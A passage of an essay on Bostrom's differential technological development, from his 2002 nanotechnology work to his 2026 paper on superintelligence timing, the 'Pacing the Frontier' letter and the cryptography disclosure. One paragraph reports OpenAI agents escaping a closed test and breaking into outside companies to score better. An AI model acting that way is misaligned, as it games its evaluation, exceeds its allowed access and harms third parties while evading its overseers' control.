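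Bostrom also criticizes determinism. He objects to a Guardian article, headlined "There is no stop-button in the race of human re-engineering", for treating future technology as a force of nature, when it depends on investment and on whether a society adopts it. Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of components on a computer chip, held for decades partly because the industry used it as a roadmap, yet others extrapolated it to all of technology. People who start from the completion conjecture can make the same mistake if they forget its condition and its unlimited timescale, and conclude that a particular machine will soon exist whatever anyone does.

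Nordmann prefers two other approaches. Ethicists can study what is already happening, including hype, honesty and how funders divide research money, or they can wait until a definite problem appears, as happened when scientists began to worry about toxic nanoparticles.

Bostrom has a good reply to much of this. He generally keeps his claims conditional. In *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions*, his advice to study earlier revolutions depends on two conditions, that nanotechnology will eventually amount to a revolution and that people are going to attempt nanoethics at all. Waiting for a definite problem works with toxic particles, because scientists can study the damage and regulators can then act, but it doesn't work with existential risks. Funders also have to make decisions now, as Nordmann himself recognises, and they can't judge a grant for research on molecular assemblers without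 asking what assemblers would do and how likely they are. In a 2009 report for the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, an American programme to help governments and the public anticipate nanotechnology's effects, the philosopher Ronald Sandler similarly listed "too soon to tell" among the common misconceptions about nanotechnology's ethics.

The argument about scarce concern is harder to answer. A few philosophers thinking about assemblers probably did no harm, but a legislature has time for only a few technologies a year, and hearings on imaginary ones use time it could have spent on real ones. Nordmann also distinguishes in a note between what the laws of nature permit and what people can build. Bostrom's conjecture depends on the gap between these being unimportant, and he admits it might not be. Someone could accept the conjecture as a rough guide and still reasonably doubt that anyone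 will ever build a molecular factory.

Events since 2007 have not clearly supported either of them. Nordmann's list of foreshortened conditionals includes indefinite lifespans and molecular manufacturing, which still look remote. It also includes brain interfaces that threaten mental privacy and machines with so much agency that criminal law has to take account of them. Surgeons have since implanted devices that turn a paralysed person's attempted speech into text, Colorado extended its privacy law to neural data in 2024, and lawyers now seriously debate who is liable when an AI agent does damage. The list would therefore have been only partly reliable as a guide to what could safely be ignored.

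## Differential technological development, from 2002 to 2026

A government that can't prevent a dangerous technology may still be able to influence which other technologies exist when it arrives. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) doubted that anyone could prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent states and limited surveillance. For some technologies, an imperfect ban is good enough. The ozone layer can recover even if a few factories keep making the chemicals that destroy it. But a single violation could be fatal if the banned technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild.

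Bostrom thought people have some power over how fast technologies develop, and perhaps over their order. Differential technological development relies on this power, and he most wanted to speed up technologies that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, it would mean deploying defences before many independent powers could attack. He considered developments that help attack and defence equally to be neutral, or an advantage if a "responsible" country makes them. Most governments consider themselves responsible, so many could use this exception to justify developing such technologies.

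Bostrom thanked Bill Joy for discussions about the paper, but his policy is milder than Joy's relinquishment because it mostly changes when technologies arrive. But Bostrom also imagined a case in which a laboratory had just built a general-purpose molecular assembler, designs for destructive replicators were already on the Internet, and some country refused all controls. If persuasion failed, he thought, other countries would have to threaten or use force, even if that country had not attacked anyone.

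Neither Bostrom's abstract for the 2007 chapter nor his précis, *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions*, uses the term "differential technological development". He comes closest in the précis, where he asks assessors to consider what further technologies a revolution will make possible. The rule still partly answers the chapter's problem, because people can apply it without foreseeing everything a technology will do. A health ministry may not know how genetic engineering will change family life in a century, but it can tell that it wants the vaccine to arrive before the engineered virus.

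### How risk builds up before a defence arrives

Bostrom expected destructive nanobots to be considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence against them, so he thought there would probably be a "period of vulnerability" before the defence was ready. If each year of this period carried a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 18 per cent over ten years (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and about 10 per cent over five.

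The table applies these invented figures to a dangerous technology due in year 20 and a defence due in year 30.

| What changes | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Gap | Risk during the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 20 | Year 30 | 10 years | 18% |
| Defence comes five years sooner | Year 20 | Year 25 | 5 years | 10% |
| Danger comes five years later | Year 25 | Year 30 | 5 years | 10% |
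| Both come five years sooner | Year 15 | Year 25 | 10 years | 18% |
| All research goes twice as fast | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 years | 10% |

Speeding up the defence and delaying the dangerous technology reduce this risk equally, but a delay also postpones whatever good that technology would do. Speeding up everything, as in the last row, also reduces the risk, but this assumes that the yearly risk stays at 2 per cent. If attackers also work twice as fast and the risk rises to 4 per cent a year, the five-year gap carries a risk of 18 per cent and the benefit disappears.

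Bostrom accepted that developing defences against terrorists first might not end the danger, because states with nanotechnology might still enter an arms race in which each side had a strong incentive to strike first.

### Superintelligence or nanotechnology first

In 2002 Bostrom thought that superintelligence should come before molecular nanotechnology. People would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. Once it existed, it could advise on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology enough to shorten the period between the arrival of replicators and that of adequate defences. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

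Bostrom repeated the argument in his 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive the risks of both technologies, but if superintelligence comes first and goes well, humanity may have to survive only the risk from superintelligence. Suppose each technology carries a 20 per cent risk and a successful superintelligence would remove the risk from nanotechnology. The total risk is then 20 per cent if superintelligence comes first and 36 per cent if nanotechnology does.

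The argument's weak point is its assumption that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If superintelligence would carry a 40 per cent risk now but only 20 per cent after another few decades of safety research, and nanotechnology carries a 20 per cent risk of its own, the total risk is 40 per cent with superintelligence first and 36 per cent with nanotechnology first. In that case, nanotechnology should come first.

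In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom dealt with this by separating two kinds of risk. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, grows with the time people spend exposed to it, which is a reason to hurry. A step risk comes from making a transition, and may depend much more on how well people prepare than on how long the transition takes. The arrival of superintelligence is mainly a step risk, so more time to work out how to control it would help if people used it. On his website, Bostrom now says that people mostly spent the years since the book "on the couch munching potato chips" instead of preparing.

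He also changed his emphasis on uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer. In 2002 he had mentioned it as the main possible exception to putting superintelligence first, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier and uploading might be a better route to superintelligence than AI. By 2014 he worried that research meant to copy whole brains might first teach engineers enough to build an AI that borrowed some of the brain's methods without having a human character. Funding brain scanning for safety could then lead to the kind of AI the funder wanted to avoid.

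The technologies have so far been arriving in the order Bostrom preferred, with AI far ahead of molecular manufacturing. Nobody seems to have chosen this order for his reasons, since AI was easier to build and sell.

### Later versions of the idea

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that some level of technology makes devastation extremely likely unless the world gets much better at policing individuals and at governing itself globally.

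Bostrom's best-known example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon with simple equipment and materials. If just one person in a million wanted to use one, that would be about 8,000 people today. Differential development is of limited use here, because there may be no defence to speed up, and delay helps only until somebody makes the discovery. Bostrom therefore considered drastic alternatives, including having everyone wear a device that records them continuously, though he was aware of how a tyrant could misuse it.

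*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* calls the hypothesis a "wet blanket" over the belief that political liberty and technological progress support each other. If progress carries even a small chance of catastrophe, that chance can outweigh very large benefits, and the liberty that encourages invention becomes dangerous too. The conflict is real and dates back to the original proposal. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing "as vigorously as possible", but surveillance can protect people from terrorists while leaving them much less protected from their own government.

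In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed a more practical version called differential technology development. They distinguished three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Safety technologies make a risky technology less harmful, as a containment building does for a nuclear reactor. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, protect against harm from other sources. Substitutes, such as solar power in place of coal, provide a similar benefit with less danger. The policy has precedent, since governments have promoted low-emission energy for decades. Substitutes also make it easier to delay a risky technology, because people don't have to give up its benefits.

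Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, reached a similar position from a different political starting point. In a 2023 essay he proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, and he wanted the "d" to suggest decentralisation and democracy too. He favoured cleaner indoor air, more secure software and tools that help people judge information without a central authority deciding what is true. He hoped that if defence were easy enough, nobody would have to be trusted with the power to watch or control everyone else.

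A year later, in January 2025, Buterin accepted that this might not be enough for superintelligence. He suggested legal liability first. If that proved too weak, he would consider building large-scale AI hardware so that governments could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. This is a surprising amount of central control for an advocate of decentralisation to consider, although the shutdown would apply to everyone at once and so would not favour any company or state.

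### Objections to the rule

People are often wrong about which technologies will protect people. Richard Gatling said that he invented his rapid-fire gun partly so that armies could be smaller and fewer soldiers would die of disease. A funder who applies Bostrom's rule has to make the kind of forecast that Bostrom elsewhere considers unreliable. The reply is that the funder needs to know only whether a technology helps defence more than attack. Sometimes that is fairly clear, as with hospital air filters, which have no known practical use in attacking a city. It is much less clear for surveillance or most AI research.

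Many technologies have both beneficial and dangerous effects. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who tried to make a contraceptive virus to control mice and accidentally made a form of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half the vaccinated ones. The result soon appeared in the open literature. In AI, researchers interested in safety helped develop training from human feedback, which made language models better behaved but also much easier to sell.

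The rule is still useful when research has dual uses, but the calculation is less favourable. In the earlier example, suppose a programme brings the defence five years closer and, by accident, brings the danger three years closer. The gap shrinks only from ten years to eight, and the risk falls from 18 to 15 per cent. If the programme brings the danger six years closer, the gap grows to eleven years and the risk rises to 20 per cent. So a project with a protective purpose, or even a protective result, reduces the risk only if it speeds up the defence more than the danger.

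Slowing a technology also requires cooperation from people who would profit by refusing, and monitoring them costs money. Speeding up a defence is usually easier, since one foundation can fund a vaccine without anyone's permission. This is a good reason to start with the defensive half of Bostrom's rule. It may also explain why the rule's supporters often discuss vaccines but rarely name a laboratory they would close.

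Even a well-chosen grant can achieve little if other funders respond by moving their money elsewhere. Suppose a foundation gives $10 million to research on defences, and a government, seeing that the field now has money, moves $8 million of its own out. The field has gained only $2 million, and if the government's money goes to the dangerous technology, the grant may have done harm. Other funders can instead follow a respected foundation into a neglected field. A foundation can ask them about their plans before it decides, though they may not know.

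### Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to the question of when superintelligence should arrive. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. If it raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it at once would increase people's expected lifespan even at a 96 per cent risk of killing everyone, because a 4 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages 56 years.

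This calculation counts only people who are already alive and compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. In his simplest model, which has no discounting of future years, the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. With his death rates of 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400, and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, the threshold is about 19 per cent. If the risk began at 50 per cent, reaching it would take a little over nine years. If safety work halved the risk each year, it would be worth waiting until the risk was about 3 per cent, but that would take only four years.

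Many people will find it hard to accept a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone, and the number depends heavily on leaving out future generations. Bostrom says in a note that he found in earlier work that even very long delays can be justified from an impersonal point of view if they reduce existential risk. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he appears to have replied that he would not defend the paper's perspective as the correct one.

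The paper's more useful addition to the 2002 rule is about when to slow down. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up greatly once researchers can study the actual system, then slow again as they solve the easier problems. A pause of a few months at that stage could therefore do more good than a much longer one earlier. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It depends on someone being able to pause at that stage, and Bostrom notes that the leading developers are at most a few months apart.

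The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström had suggested that *Superintelligence* might prove the most important alarm bell since Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. But in *Full speed ahead*, he calls the new paper's position accelerationist and, in the present circumstances, "abhorrent". This is fair to the first half of Bostrom's slogan, and in many of his scenarios the best policy speeds up development. But Bostrom also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he wants developers to be ready to slow down near the end.

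### A letter and a warning in 2026

Two events in 2026 fit differential development well, though there is no sign that Bostrom's chapter inspired either. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed it. By 2 August, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

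The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as the blogger thezvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wanted the option to slow down so that there would be time for security measures and oversight, because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

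Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the events that had made this more urgent. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test and broken into at least two outside companies to score better. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said developers might have to pace AI to give society time "to harden".

That is close to Bostrom's reasoning in 2002, but pacing AI is differential only if work on defences continues in the meantime. If security research stops too, both dates move back and the gap between them stays the same. Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, or it might move development to less cooperative countries. He is more hopeful about a short agreement between two close rivals, with inspectors checking that their largest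 AI centres are idle. Such an agreement would need the sort of tools the letter requested.

The other event was a joint statement on 5 December, in which Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the Internet. The companies had promptly told the American government. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods, and began adding safeguards to stop their models helping with new attacks.

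They also brought forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers and does not share these weaknesses. The companies had expected the move to take several years and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), they and six other large technology companies had urged everyone to switch as soon as possible.

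This is a clearer example than the letter, because the companies delayed the attack and sped up the defence at the same time. They could do so because the defence already existed. The American standards agency started looking for new algorithms in 2016 and published its first finished standards in 2024, out of concern about quantum computers that still can't break ordinary encryption. When nobody can predict what is coming, it is best to have defences like this one, which people built against one danger and which turned out to work against another that few of them had been thinking about.

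The case also shows the problem of dual use, since the AI that found the weaknesses for the defenders could have found them for an attacker. The companies wrote that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research, so secrecy may not give people much time. The time they need depends on how fast they can replace their software. A hospital that takes until 2032 to do so will be exposed for much longer than Anthropic, and an attacker who rediscovers the method will probably attack the hospital first.
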